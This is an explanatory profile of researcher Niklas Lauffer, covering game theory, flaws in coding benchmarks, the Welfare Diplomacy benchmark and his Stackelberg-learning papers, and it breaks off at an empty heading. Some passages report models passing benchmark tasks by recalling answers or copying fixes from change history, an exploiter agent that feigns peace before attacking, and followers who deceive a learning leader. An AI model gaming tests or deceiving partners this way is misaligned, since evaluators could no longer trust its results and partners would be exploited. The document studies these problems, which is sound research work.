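# Niklas Lauffer on multi-agent risks and the Welfare Diplomacy benchmark

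## Niklas Lauffer's career and views, and the game theory his work uses

Niklas Lauffer is a computer scientist who studies how AI agents behave, and how they go wrong, when they interact with other agents, which may be people or AI systems. An agent here is any system that observes its surroundings and acts on them over many steps, such as a robot, a game-playing program or a language model that runs commands on a computer. His field, cooperative AI, is still small and takes much of its vocabulary from game theory.

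Lauffer was an undergraduate at the University of Texas at Austin from 2017 to 2021, where he worked in Ufuk Topcu's group on autonomous systems. His CV lists quadcopter flight software from those years, along with two summers, 2019 and 2020, at NASA Ames Research Center, where he developed rules for when to redo a schedule of tasks whose length is uncertain. In 2021 he moved to UC Berkeley for a PhD under Stuart Russell and Sanjit Seshia, which he finished in 2026. The Cooperative AI Foundation chose him as one of its first PhD fellows from 177 applications, according to its *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*. He spent the summer of 2025 as an intern at Scale AI, which builds training data and tests for AI models.

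Lauffer said in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight*, an interview dated 2 July 2026, that he would join Google DeepMind as a research scientist. He said he would work on "agentic safety", by which he means enforcing safety guarantees on language-model agents that act in the real world. This is the latest public information about the move, and it is unconfirmed whether he has started.

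### Two drivers on a road

Most of the game theory in Lauffer's papers fits into one small example. Ann and Bob drive towards each other on a road with no markings and no traffic law. Each must keep to their own left or their own right. If they choose the same side they pass safely and each earns 1. If they choose differently they meet head-on and each earns 0. (In each cell, Ann's payoff comes before Bob's.)

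| | Bob keeps left | Bob keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A *policy* is a rule for what an agent does in each situation it may meet. This game has only one situation, so a policy is "keep left", "keep right" or a random mixture of the two. A *best response* is a policy that earns an agent the most, given what the other agents do. If Bob keeps left, Ann's best response is to keep left too.

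A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. Ann and Bob are in equilibrium if both keep left or both keep right. They are also in equilibrium if each tosses a coin to choose a side. Ann then passes safely half the time whichever side she picks, so she can't gain by switching, and neither can Bob. Each earns ½ on average.

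That result is poor for both of them, and it is not *Pareto-efficient*. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no other available outcome is better for one agent without being worse for another. Here, agreeing on the left would raise both coin-tossers from ½ to 1. So an equilibrium can be stable and still leave everybody worse off than they need to be.

Ann and Bob have identical goals, which makes this a *common-interest* game. It becomes a *mixed-motive* game if Ann's car suits driving on the left and Bob's suits the right. Both keeping left then gives Ann 2 and Bob 1, both keeping right gives Ann 1 and Bob 2, and a crash still gives them nothing, so they both want to avoid a crash but disagree about how. The game is *zero-sum* if Bob is instead a police officer trying to block Ann's escape, so that whatever she gains he loses. The only equilibrium is then for both to toss a coin, and every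 outcome is Pareto-efficient because helping one always hurts the other. The term "general-sum" covers all of these games.

The drivers can also be learning programs. In *self-play*, an agent trains or is tested with copies of itself in the other roles. A program that learns the original road game this way will typically settle on one side and stop crashing. But the payoffs don't favour left or right, so a second training run may well settle on the other side. The two resulting programs would each have a perfect self-play score but crash every time they met. If half of all training runs settle on each side, two agents from separate runs crash half the time, which is no better than choosing sides by coin toss. These agents lack *zero-shot coordination*, the ability to work successfully with a new partner without practising together first, and a self-play score in this game is no evidence of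 that ability.

### What Lauffer argues

The crash between two well-trained drivers is a simple example of the problem Lauffer puts at the centre of his research. In the Cooperative AI Foundation interview, he describes that problem as "how agents fail when other agents' behaviour becomes out of distribution", that is, unlike anything the agent encountered in training. A driver who keeps left is out of distribution for a program trained only with drivers who keep right.

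He adds that such failures could cascade through a system of many agents. The interview does not explain how, but driving offers an example. A driver who swerves to avoid a car on the wrong side of the road is now somewhere that a third driver has never seen a car, so one agent's failure puts the next agent in an unfamiliar situation. How often this would happen among real AI agents is an empirical question that the interview does not settle.

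He also believes that safety in the real world requires dealing with humans and other agents, so he considers multi-agent interaction a critical part of making any single agent safe. It is hard to dispute that agents operate in such settings, but his view leaves open how much of the danger comes from interaction and how much from faults an agent would show on its own.

Lauffer's most contestable view is that the field should move on from static benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with fixed grading, to dynamic evaluation, which studies how behaviour changes in systems of interacting agents. Static benchmarks dominate the evaluation of AI, including for safety, but he calls them "too easily gamified, optimised towards, and disconnected from the unpredictability of real-world conditions". He has a connection to two coding benchmarks that provide a good deal of evidence on this.

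### Static benchmarks and dynamic evaluation

At Scale AI, Lauffer worked on language models that fix software bugs. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train a weaker "student" model on the work of a stronger "expert". In plain imitation, the student can make a mistake the expert would not have made, reach a situation missing from its training examples, and then make more mistakes. This problem is called covariate shift. In their method, the student starts the task and the expert takes over at a random turn, without being told that another model made the earlier moves. They keep only the attempts whose final code passes the tests, and train the student only on the expert's part. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks, their 32-billion-parameter model solved 40.0%. An earlier model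 solved 36.4% when they re-ran it, though its developers had reported 40.2%. At 7 billion parameters, their model solved 20.8% and the comparison model 15.2%.

SWE-bench Verified has since lost its standing as a measure of the best models. Its tasks come from real bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the code and the report, and hidden tests grade its fix. OpenAI, which released the set in 2024, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not reliably solve and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, most often tests that rejected correct fixes. Every frontier model the company probed could also reproduce some of the original fixes or task details from memory. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page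 now carries the label "Flawed". The evaluation company Vals AI has retired the test as saturated, and its *SWE-bench Verified* page gives a top score of 97.00% as of 1 September 2026.

That top score seems inconsistent with OpenAI's audit, which described 59.4% of 138 tasks, or 82, as extremely difficult or impossible to pass even for the most capable model or human. A model that failed all 82 could not score above 84%, so one that scored 97% must have passed at least 67 of them. Some may have been more feasible than the reviewers thought. But OpenAI also found that its own GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks it had judged almost impossible. In one case, the model's written reasoning drew on details of a later release of the software, including a parameter that the tests required but the task never mentioned. This is the kind of problem Lauffer is complaining about, even if nobody meant to cheat.

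There is also evidence for his "disconnected" charge. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, rated the benchmark among the best public tests of coding agents, but noted that it focuses on simple bug fixes in familiar projects. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that project maintainers would not have accepted many of the pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that passed the automatic grader.

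Lauffer is seventh of the 22 authors on *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), one of the intended successors. It contains 1,865 harder tasks, whose reference solutions average 107 lines of code across four files. The team designed the benchmark to guard against leaked answers. The 731 public tasks come from projects whose licences discourage companies from using the code in training. The team keeps another 858 private to help detect models tuned to the public tasks, and the remaining 276 come from code it bought from start-ups. In the paper's tests, the highest scores were 43.6% on the public tasks and 17.8% on the start-up tasks, but these results are now out of date.

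OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro when it gave up on SWE-bench Verified. A day later, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported an audit of 100 SWE-Bench Pro tasks. Many of the tests barely checked the feature they were meant to test. One failed correct programs because it required the operator "is not one of" to return false for a number that was not on the list. Within months, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the company's recommendation. By then, scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark in mid-June 2026 because some models had copied the correct fix from a project's change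 history.

Lauffer's distrust of static benchmarks has held up well, including against one of his own. The case for moving to dynamic evaluation is less secure, because only some of these faults come from the tests being static. Leaked answers are one such fault, since published questions and answers can end up in training data, while a fresh situation with a live partner is much harder to memorise. Copying from the change history is a fault of the set-up, and Epoch AI prevents it by deleting the later history before a model starts work. Bad grading would remain a problem in dynamic evaluation, because someone still has to decide what counts as a good outcome, and that is probably harder for a negotiation among five agents than for a bug fix. Neither benchmark involves a second agent, so their faults are not evidence that tests with interacting agents work better.

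Fixed tests also have the advantage that other people can repeat them. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) checked its set-up by reproducing OpenAI's reported score for GPT-5.4, then charted progress since GPT-4o on one scale. Lauffer's own bug-fixing experiments also relied on repeatable tests. Starting from one student model, Lauffer and colleagues found that training on a mix of 961 corrected attempts and 961 ordinary expert attempts led to 23 more solved tasks than training on 2,000 ordinary ones. Any answers that had already leaked into the student model were present in both versions, so the comparison can be informative even where the absolute scores are not.

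Even on a fixed test, scores can depend on more than the model and the tasks. When Epoch AI upgraded the software that connects models to SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, scores rose significantly on the same tasks. But a dynamic score also depends on the choice of partners. An agent that always keeps left scores 1 among partners who keep left and 0 among partners who keep right, so an evaluator can produce any score in between by changing the mix of partners, without changing the agent. A published, fixed set of partners would make scores comparable again, but developers could then train against those partners, which brings back much of the original problem. Keeping some partners secret, as SWE-Bench Pro does with some of its tasks, seems like the obvious compromise. Lauffer does not discuss this difficulty in the interview, though it applies to Welfare Diplomacy, the 2023 benchmark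 he co-wrote in which language models play a board game against one another.

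## Welfare Diplomacy: a board game that tests whether language models cooperate

Welfare Diplomacy is a version of the board game Diplomacy in which all the players can do well at once. It is an early example of the dynamic evaluation that Lauffer now calls for. Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023) introduced the game in *Welfare Diplomacy* and tested six language models on it. They wanted to measure "cooperative capabilities", the skills that help agents achieve shared goals, such as finding a deal that suits everybody and making sure it is kept. Lauffer is the third of the paper's six authors.

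### Why standard Diplomacy was unsuitable

In standard Diplomacy, seven players each control an early twentieth-century European power. The map has 34 supply centres, and a player needs a centre for each army or fleet. Players move their units in spring and autumn, and build or remove units in winter. The first player to hold 18 centres wins. In the full version, players can exchange private messages before each move and are free to lie.

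Standard Diplomacy is zero-sum, which makes it a poor test of cooperation. The players' combined payoff never changes, so an evaluator can't use it to measure how well the group has done. Two players can gain from an alliance, but only at the expense of the other five. A skilled player therefore puts a lot of effort into deception and betrayal, and an agent trained to win would presumably learn to do the same.

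Mukobi and colleagues changed three rules:

1. After each winter, a player earns Welfare Points equal to the supply centres they hold minus the units they have on the board. A player with five centres and two units earns three points.
2. The game ends after a fixed number of years.
3. Each player tries to maximise their own points, and there is no winner.

Each unit now means one point fewer a year for its owner, but a centre with no units nearby is easy to take. The team considered a simpler fix, ending the game on a fixed date and scoring players on a function such as the square root of their number of centres. They suspected players would then just take the unowned centres and stand still. Rewarding disarmament means players also have to agree when to disarm and what to do about cheats.

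### Disarmament on a small board

The team proved two theorems about much smaller boards. The first theorem's board has at least six players, who each start with one unit in a home province that borders a neutral province. Both provinces contain a supply centre, and all the neutral provinces border one another. In the first year, every player moves into their own neutral province, so they each have two centres and one unit and earn one point a year. In the winter of some agreed year *k*, they all disband their units and start earning two points a year.

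If the game lasts *T* years, each player earns one point in each of the first *k* − 1 years and two points in each of the remaining *T* − *k* + 1. That adds up to 2*T* − *k* + 1. Over ten years, disbanding in year 1 earns each player 20 points and disbanding in year 10 earns 11. (The paper's main text describes players who wait as scoring only in the last round, which doesn't match the formula in its appendix.)

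Theorem 1 states that this plan, backed by punishment of anyone who departs from it, is a Nash equilibrium for every *k* except *T* − 2, and that disarming a year earlier is always better for everybody. So a group can be stuck at 11 points each when another equilibrium would give them 20 each.

Early disarmament gives players more welfare but is harder to enforce. If everyone waits until the last winter to disarm, units occupy all the neutral provinces, and the only tempting way to cheat is to disband early. The neighbours can then move into the empty provinces. After an early disarmament, the other players have no units, so a player who secretly keeps one and builds another can take their centres. The others then have to rebuild and coordinate a counter-attack that leaves the cheat no better off. The proof works through the possible positions and shows that they can do this if they have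 enough time.

They don't have enough time when *k* = *T* − 2. Suppose that everyone agrees to disarm in year 8 of a ten-year game, and one player builds a second unit instead:

| Winter of | Cheat's position | Cheat earns | Honest play earns | Cheat's running gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 8 | 2 centres, 2 units | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Year 9 | 4 centres, 1 unit | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Year 10 | 4 centres, 0 units | 4 | 2 | +1 |

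The game ends before the others can take the four centres back. If they had agreed on year 7, they would have had one more year to retake them, and the cheat would have finished behind. If they had agreed on year 9, the cheat would have had only one year to profit and could at best have broken even.

The threat of punishment also has to be credible, and the theorem does not establish that it is. A player who rebuilds a unit gives up a point for every winter it stays on the board, so each player might prefer to let someone else do the punishing. Mukobi and colleagues acknowledge that their equilibria are not necessarily "subgame-perfect", a stricter standard under which players must also want to carry out their threats when the time comes.

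Theorem 2 adds a bargaining problem. On a slightly different board, two players share one neutral province, so only one of them can have its centre. If everyone disarms in year 1 of a ten-year game, the player with that centre earns 20 points and the other earns 10. Either allocation can be part of a Pareto-efficient equilibrium, but each player prefers the one that gives them the centre. If both keep trying to move in, they block each other and neither gets it. The team expects similar disputes on the real map, for example over Serbia, Romania, Bulgaria and Greece.

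### Six models play for peace

The team tested GPT-4, GPT-4-base (a version without the usual chat training), GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Claude Instant 1.2 and Llama 2 70B, giving them written instructions but no extra training. Each turn, a model saw the rules, the state of the board, recent orders and summaries of past messages. It then wrote private reasoning, orders for its units and messages to other players. Games lasted ten years with three message rounds a turn, and the team ran five games per condition. In the main test, the same model played all seven powers.

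The main score is root Nash welfare. For each player *i*, let *u*ᵢ be their total points divided by the number of years. Nash welfare is the product of the seven values, and its seventh root puts the result back on the scale of points per year:

(*u*₁ × *u*₂ × … × *u*₇)^(1/7)

Multiplying the scores rewards equality. If six players average 5.5 points a year and the seventh averages 1, their total is 34, or about 4.86 per player, but the root Nash welfare is about 4.31. If any player earns nothing, the root Nash welfare is zero.

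The players get the best possible result by dividing all 34 centres as evenly as they can in the first year and then disbanding every unit. Six players then have five centres each and one has four, so the maximum score is (5⁶ × 4)^(1/7), or about 4.84 points a year.

GPT-4 scored highest. Claude 2.0 also beat a random policy, but many of the models did no better than random, and Claude Instant 1.2 came last. The paper shows these scores in a chart without exact values. Its abstract's claim that state-of-the-art models attain "high social welfare" is fair for the top two but not for the whole group. Most of the models could produce valid orders, so failure to follow the format does not fully explain the weak scores.

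Games with more rounds of messages had higher welfare, and removing messages lowered it significantly. GPT-4's games were very peaceful. Its agents took unowned centres, soon began disbanding units, and did not rearm. They hardly bargained. In one game, the agent playing Austria announced a move towards Bulgaria, then gave way as soon as Turkey's agent said it was going there too. Giving way like this avoids the deadlock in Theorem 2, but it is weak evidence that GPT-4 could settle a dispute in which neither side wanted to concede.

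### What happened when one player attacked

A peace among seven copies of the same model may last only because none of them tries to break it. To test this, the team built an exploiter that switches between two policies:

1. It starts by playing as GPT-4, so it talks peacefully and disarms like the others.
2. Once the other players have ten or fewer units between them, or three years have passed, it switches to a conquest policy. Other researchers had trained this policy by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to play standard Diplomacy without messages.
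3. Once it holds more than ten centres, or only two years remain, it switches back to GPT-4, disbands its units and collects Welfare Points.

The team had first tried prompting language models to exploit the others, but this worked much less well.

They measured *exploitability*, here the extra points a player gets by using the exploiter instead of the policy everyone else follows. A single exploiter profited at the other players' expense. Two exploiters conquered more of the map but had to share it, and the team had not designed them to work together. The score for a pair also counts only the smaller of the two gains, because the deviation must be worthwhile to both. Adding a second exploiter therefore lowered the measured exploitability, even though the other players lost more territory.

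The victims often failed to defend themselves or to organise a joint response. In one game, Russia captured all of Turkey's supply centres, and the GPT-4 agent playing Turkey then wrote in its private reasoning that it was still "optimistic about our collective commitment to peace and welfare". Elsewhere, an Austrian agent noticed that Germany was being aggressive and disbanded its last unit anyway, so naivety about other players' intentions is only part of the explanation. The GPT-4 agents disarmed much as players do in Theorem 1, but without the punishment that makes disarmament an equilibrium.

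The team also compared the new game with standard Diplomacy, using similar agents without the welfare instructions. Those agents captured centres from one another much more often, and routinely called their attacks defensive. This supports the claim that the new rules discourage fighting, but it doesn't show that they produce more skilful cooperation, because standard Diplomacy rewards conquest and the instructions for Welfare Diplomacy suggested that a player with strong peaceful alliances might do well to disband units.

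### How far to trust the results

Five games per condition is a small sample, and the exploitation results are even less reliable. The team ran only one game for each set of exploiters, so the error bars on those results understate the uncertainty. They also reported the highest gain among several sets, which tends to favour a lucky game. However, a better attacker might have gained more. It seems safe to conclude that these agents were exploitable, but not to rank the models closely on exploitability.

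The welfare scores also come from self-play, so they don't show how a model would cooperate with a different one. The team designed the prompts on GPT-4, which may have given it an advantage. Removing or changing parts of the prompt sometimes raised Claude Instant 1.2's welfare, but never to the level of random play.

Experienced Diplomacy players who gave feedback on the rules mostly liked them. But they thought it extremely unlikely that all seven players would agree on peace early and stick to it, and they expected betrayals near the end. They were guessing, since they had not yet played the game, but they know how humans behave in Diplomacy. Their prediction suggests that GPT-4's long periods of peace may reflect the model's tendencies more than the rules.

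### Tests of newer models

At least one team has run Welfare Diplomacy on a much newer model than those tested in 2023. In *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?*, Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae (2026) used the game to study translation errors. Seven copies of Google's Gemma 4 31B played four-year games with five message rounds per phase, and the team ran each set-up five times. Meaningful messages produced higher Nash welfare than either silence or random messages, which agrees with the 2023 result. In some games, translation software turned "disarmament" into "armament". Games with more of these errors tended to have more failed orders and more clashes between units, but the correlations were modest (0.32 and 0.34).

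Mohammed and colleagues did not include an exploiter. Their welfare scores are not comparable with those from 2023, because players spend the first years acquiring centres and disbanding units, and those years count for more in a four-year average.

Language models look much less peaceful in other tests. Many of these tests use the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In one version, each player earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the other earns nothing. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two self-interested players both defect and earn 1 each.

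In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models on this game and three others with a similar conflict between individual and group gain. When the models played once, the recent ones nearly always defected, but the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates, the average score was 0.072.

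But Tewolde and colleagues had told each model to maximise its own points, and defecting is the correct way to do that in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Welfare Diplomacy lasts for many game years, so players can make cooperation worthwhile by punishing cheats. The closest condition in CoopEval is repeated play with the same partner, which raised the average score to 0.587. Letting models delegate their choice to a mediator raised it to 0.695, and contracts with payments between players raised it to 0.801. Welfare Diplomacy has neither mediators nor contracts of this kind to enforce promises. In a later post, *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde cautions that other versions of the mechanisms could rank differently.

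The wording of a task also seems to matter a great deal. For *GT-HarmBench*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,535 two-player scenarios about serious risks, such as rival defence ministers deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. Fifteen models, each playing against itself, failed to choose the socially best action in 39% of cases. In the Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios, the models cooperated 47% of the time on average, ranging from 98% for Claude 4.5 Opus to 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Claude 4.5 Sonnet cooperated in 75% of these scenarios and GPT-5.2 in 59%, yet both nearly always defected in CoopEval's one-shot games. This is probably because *GT-HarmBench* presented a realistic dilemma with human consequences, while CoopEval presented a game and an instruction to score points.

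*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) provides similar evidence from standard Diplomacy. It presents a framework that lets ordinary language models play the full game. The model under test plays France in 20 games against six copies of a smaller model, Devstral-Small. Its score rises with how long it survives, how many centres it holds and how early it wins, so a high score is evidence of competitive skill, not joint welfare. In a separate experiment, more aggressive prompts cut the share of orders in which Mistral-Small's units stayed put from 58.9% to 24.1%. A language model's peacefulness in Diplomacy therefore depends partly on its instructions, and the GPT-4 agents' peacefulness may also be partly due to their prompts.

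Duffy and colleagues also tested how easily a model could persuade its enemies. In their test, every other power considered Turkey an enemy, and Mistral-Small played all those powers. Lies and apologies from Turkey improved relations more often than appeals to reason or fairness. So at least one small model from 2025 was still credulous in the way that Mukobi and colleagues saw in GPT-4.

GovSim, a 2024 simulation, is closer to Welfare Diplomacy because its players talk and meet repeatedly. The agents play villagers who share a limited resource and discuss its use each month. According to EuroSafe AI's *Multi-Agent AI Safety*, a research group's summary of its work, most models failed to sustain the resource, with survival rates below 54%. But GovSim has no armies and no territory to seize. None of the later tests, including GovSim, checks whether models can keep the peace among seven armed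 players when one of them attacks, a task GPT-4 failed in 2023.

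## Three papers on what an agent must learn about another agent or its task

Some GPT-4 agents in Welfare Diplomacy lost territory because they misjudged a neighbour. Three papers with Lauffer as first author study the more general question of how much an agent must learn about another agent or a task before it can act well. They use mathematics and small simulated games rather than language models.

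### Learning what an opponent wants

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy, and a follower sees it and responds. Security agencies, including at Los Angeles Airport, have used such models to plan random patrols. The leader's best strategy depends on what the follower wants, which the leader often doesn't know.

Lauffer, Ghasemi and colleagues (2022), in *No-Regret Learning in Dynamic Stackelberg Games*, designed an algorithm for a leader who has to learn this during play. Their main example is a group of park rangers facing a poacher. Each month goes as follows:

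1. The rangers look at the current state, which is the month and their remaining budget.
2. They commit to a mixed strategy, a probability of patrolling each region.
3. The poacher sees these probabilities and sets snares in the region that is best for him. The rangers observe his choice.
4. The rangers draw the actual patrol at random from their probabilities.
5. They receive a reward, and the game moves to the next state.

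Each episode lasts a fixed number of months, and the game lasts *T* episodes. The rangers know their own rewards, how the state changes and which animals live where. They don't know how much the poacher values each animal or how much he fears being caught. The algorithm models his payoff as a weighted sum of *p* known features with unknown weights. With three types of animal and a penalty for being caught, *p* is 4.

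*Regret* is the expected reward the rangers could have earned if they had known the weights from the start, minus the expected reward from the strategies they actually use, added up over all *T* episodes. An algorithm is "no-regret" if the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero as *T* grows.

In a smaller park with rhinos in the north and elephants in the south, rangers can learn how much a poacher values a rhino relative to an elephant from where he goes. Suppose they patrol one region at a time, and a poacher who is caught loses the animal but faces no other penalty. If the rangers patrol the north 60% of the time and he still goes there, he prefers a 40% chance of a rhino to a 60% chance of an elephant, so a rhino must be worth at least 1.5 elephants to him. If he goes south when they patrol the north 75% of the time, a rhino is worth at most 3 elephants to him.

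The algorithm keeps every set of weights that fits the responses so far. Before each episode it makes the "optimistic" choice, which is the strategy and remaining weights that together would give the leader the highest reward. Suppose the rangers want above all to keep the poacher away from the rhinos, and then to catch him in the south as often as possible. They should patrol the north just enough to drive him south. The most favorable possibility is that a rhino is worth 1.5 elephants to him, because patrolling the north a little over 60% of the time would then be enough. If he goes south, the rangers have the result they hoped for, and if he goes north, they learn that a rhino is worth more to him than that.

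The rangers could waste a lot of time moving up in small steps, such as from 60.1% to 60.2%, and learn almost nothing from each mistake. The algorithm therefore adds a margin, ε. If the rangers start at 62% instead, a wrong guess rules out every value below about 1.63. A wider margin means fewer mistakes but a slightly worse strategy in every episode.

Lauffer and colleagues proved that the algorithm makes at most (2/ε)^(*p*−1) mistakes. The margin costs an amount proportional to ε in each of the *T* episodes. Setting ε to 2*T*^(−1/*p*) balances the two costs, and with high probability the total regret is then at most of order

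*T*^(1−1/*p*)

This grows more slowly than *T*, so the average regret goes to zero, but it may do so slowly. Halving the guaranteed average takes 16 times as many episodes with four features and 1,024 times as many with ten. The team considers this dependence on *p* the most limiting part of the result, and suspects that a better analysis or algorithm could improve it. The bound does not depend on the number of states, because the model assumes that the poacher wants the same things in every state.

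The team also compared the algorithm with Q-learning, a common form of model-free reinforcement learning that estimates the value of each action by trial and error. Their algorithm earned significantly more in random games with nine states, but Q-learning was at a disadvantage. It needs a finite list of actions, so the team restricted it to probabilities in steps of a tenth. With four actions, that makes 286 possible mixtures in each state and 2,574 values to learn in all, while the paper's other tests on random games last only 20 episodes. Q-learning also starts without the new algorithm's knowledge of rewards and state changes. The comparison is good evidence for using that knowledge when it is available. However, the new algorithm is computationally demanding, since it has to solve a hard optimisation problem for every state and every possible response before each episode.

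### What if the follower lies?

The guarantee requires a myopic follower, who always does what is best for him at that moment. A patient poacher could do better by misleading the rangers. Suppose a rhino is worth two elephants to him. If he is honest, he goes south once the rangers patrol the north more than two-thirds of the time. But he could keep going north until they patrol there 75% of the time, so that they conclude a rhino is worth three elephants to him. He does slightly worse while pretending, but afterwards the rangers patrol the south only 25% of the time instead of 33%, so he gets more elephants. The algorithm can't detect the lie, because all his responses fit a possible set of weights.

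Other researchers had already studied this problem. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) named it, and Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, proved that a follower can always compute fake preferences that are optimal or nearly optimal for misleading the leader. In one version of their example, an honest follower earns 0.1 and the leader 0.9, but a deceptive follower can earn 1 and leave the leader with 0. A no-regret algorithm does not protect the leader from this. According to *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (2024), a leader using one eventually learns the best strategy against whatever rule the follower uses, so a follower who knows the leader's rewards can pick a rule that leads to an outcome he prefers.

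One remedy is for the leader to react slowly. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, studied followers who value a payoff in the next round at only γ times the same payoff now. If the leader waits *D* rounds before using an observation, a lie lowers the follower's payoff immediately but can raise it only later. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the follower will then give up at most γ^*D*/(1 − γ) in any round to mislead the leader. For γ = 0.9 and a delay of 50 rounds, that is about 0.05. The leader still needs an algorithm that tolerates small lies, and the delay has to grow as the follower becomes more patient.

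Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*, studied a follower who is as patient as the leader. In simple pricing, a seller facing such a buyer can't do better than to charge one fixed price. Albert and colleagues showed that pricing is unusual in this respect. In random games, the probability that the leader can use learning to beat the best fixed strategy approaches 1 as the number of possible follower types grows. This is a weaker result than vanishing regret, and it requires the leader to know in advance how likely each type is. Neither remedy deals with a budget that carries over between rounds, so the rangers' full problem is still harder than the ones these papers solve.

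### Learning a task from examples

The rangers know which features matter to the poacher and only have to learn how much each one matters, but sometimes an agent has to work out the rules of a task from scratch. Lauffer and Yalcinkaya (equal first authors) and colleagues developed a method for this in *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations* (2022).

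A deterministic finite automaton is a simple machine that reads a sequence of events one at a time. It has a fixed number of states, and its current state and the next event determine its next state. The automaton accepts the sequence if the automaton finishes in one of the states designated as "accepting", and rejects it otherwise.

Suppose a robot's task is to reach the charger and never touch lava. Two small automata can describe this task. The charger automaton starts in a rejecting state and moves permanently to an accepting state when the robot touches the charger. The lava automaton starts in an accepting state and moves permanently to a rejecting state when the robot touches lava. The robot succeeds only if both automata accept.

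| What the robot touches | Charger automaton | Lava automaton | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor, charger | Accepts | Accepts | Success |
| Floor, floor | Rejects | Accepts | Failure |
| Lava, charger | Accepts | Rejects | Failure |

A single automaton could do this with three states, so splitting the task saves no states here, but it saves many in larger tasks. To check that a robot has visited ten places in any order, a single automaton needs 1,024 states, one for each set of places the robot has visited so far. Ten separate automata need only two states each and are much easier to read.

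Lauffer and colleagues start with sequences labelled as successes or failures and look for the small automata as follows:

1. They combine the sequences into a tree, in which sequences with the same beginning share a branch.
2. They fix the number of automata and the number of states in each, starting with the smallest sizes.
3. They run a SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. The solver tries to assign each point in the tree to a state in each automaton, so that the same state and event always lead to the same next state. Every automaton must accept every success, and at least one must reject each failure.
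4. If there is no solution, they add a state to one of the automata and try again. If there is one, they keep it and skip all larger combinations.

The task can be divided up because only at least one automaton has to reject each failure. The charger automaton can accept "lava, charger" because the lava automaton rejects it. One sentence in the paper is written as if all the automata must reject a failure, but the formal rule and the proof require only at least one to do so. The search can return several answers if none is smaller than another in every respect. For example, it can return one pair of automata with three states each and another pair with two and four.

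An automaton can fit the examples and still describe the wrong task. The three sequences in the table also fit an automaton with two states, failure and success, that switches between them whenever the robot touches either lava or the charger. This automaton would accept a sequence in which the robot walks into the lava and stops there. Adding that sequence as a labelled failure would rule out this automaton, but someone would have to think of adding it.

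The team tested how well the method scales on tasks that require several events to happen in the right order. Given ten examples and ten minutes, the method could find up to 11 automata with two kinds of event and up to 8 with four. As the team expected, learning a single automaton was faster because it is an easier problem.

Memory was a serious bottleneck, so *Efficient Decomposition Identification of Deterministic Finite Automata from Examples* (Meng, An and colleagues, 2025) replaced the tree with a smaller graph that also merges many of the branches' endings. On 1,090 problems with four kinds of event and six automata, the original program solved 72 and ran out of memory on most of the others, while the new one solved 1,089. On problems that took both programs at least five seconds, the new one was between 1.4 and 80.3 times faster.

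### Learning a task by watching an expert

Labelled failures are often hard to get, so Lauffer and colleagues also combined their method with an existing one that learns from unlabelled demonstrations. The existing method proposes labelled examples that might explain an expert's behaviour, passes them to the SAT-based search, and scores the task the search returns. The score, where lower is better, is the number of bits needed to describe the task plus the number needed to describe the demonstrations, assuming the expert was trying to do that task.

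For instance, a robot may take a long detour around lava on its way to the charger. If its only task is to reach the charger, the detour is surprising and takes many bits to describe. Adding an automaton for avoiding lava lengthens the task description but makes the detour unsurprising, so the combined length of the two descriptions may well fall. This reasoning only works if the expert, here the robot, is reasonably good at the task, because a robot that wandered at random would make many detours unrelated to it.

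The team tried this in a grid world where wind sometimes blew the agent off course. The expert had to reach one kind of tile and avoid another. If it touched a third kind, it also had to touch a fourth before finishing. The method used two demonstrations to find a set of automata that matched the task exactly. An earlier study had learned a single automaton from the same example, but that automaton allowed a sequence of visits that the task forbids. The two approaches took about the same time. The result is encouraging, but it comes from only one task, which divides neatly into parts.

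Lauffer has since worked on automata embeddings (2024), a way to pretrain a neural network to represent multi-step plans so that an agent more quickly learns to carry them out. His *Publications* page also lists a 2025 paper, *Learning Symbolic Task Decompositions for Multi-Agent Teams*.

### What an agent needs to know about its partner

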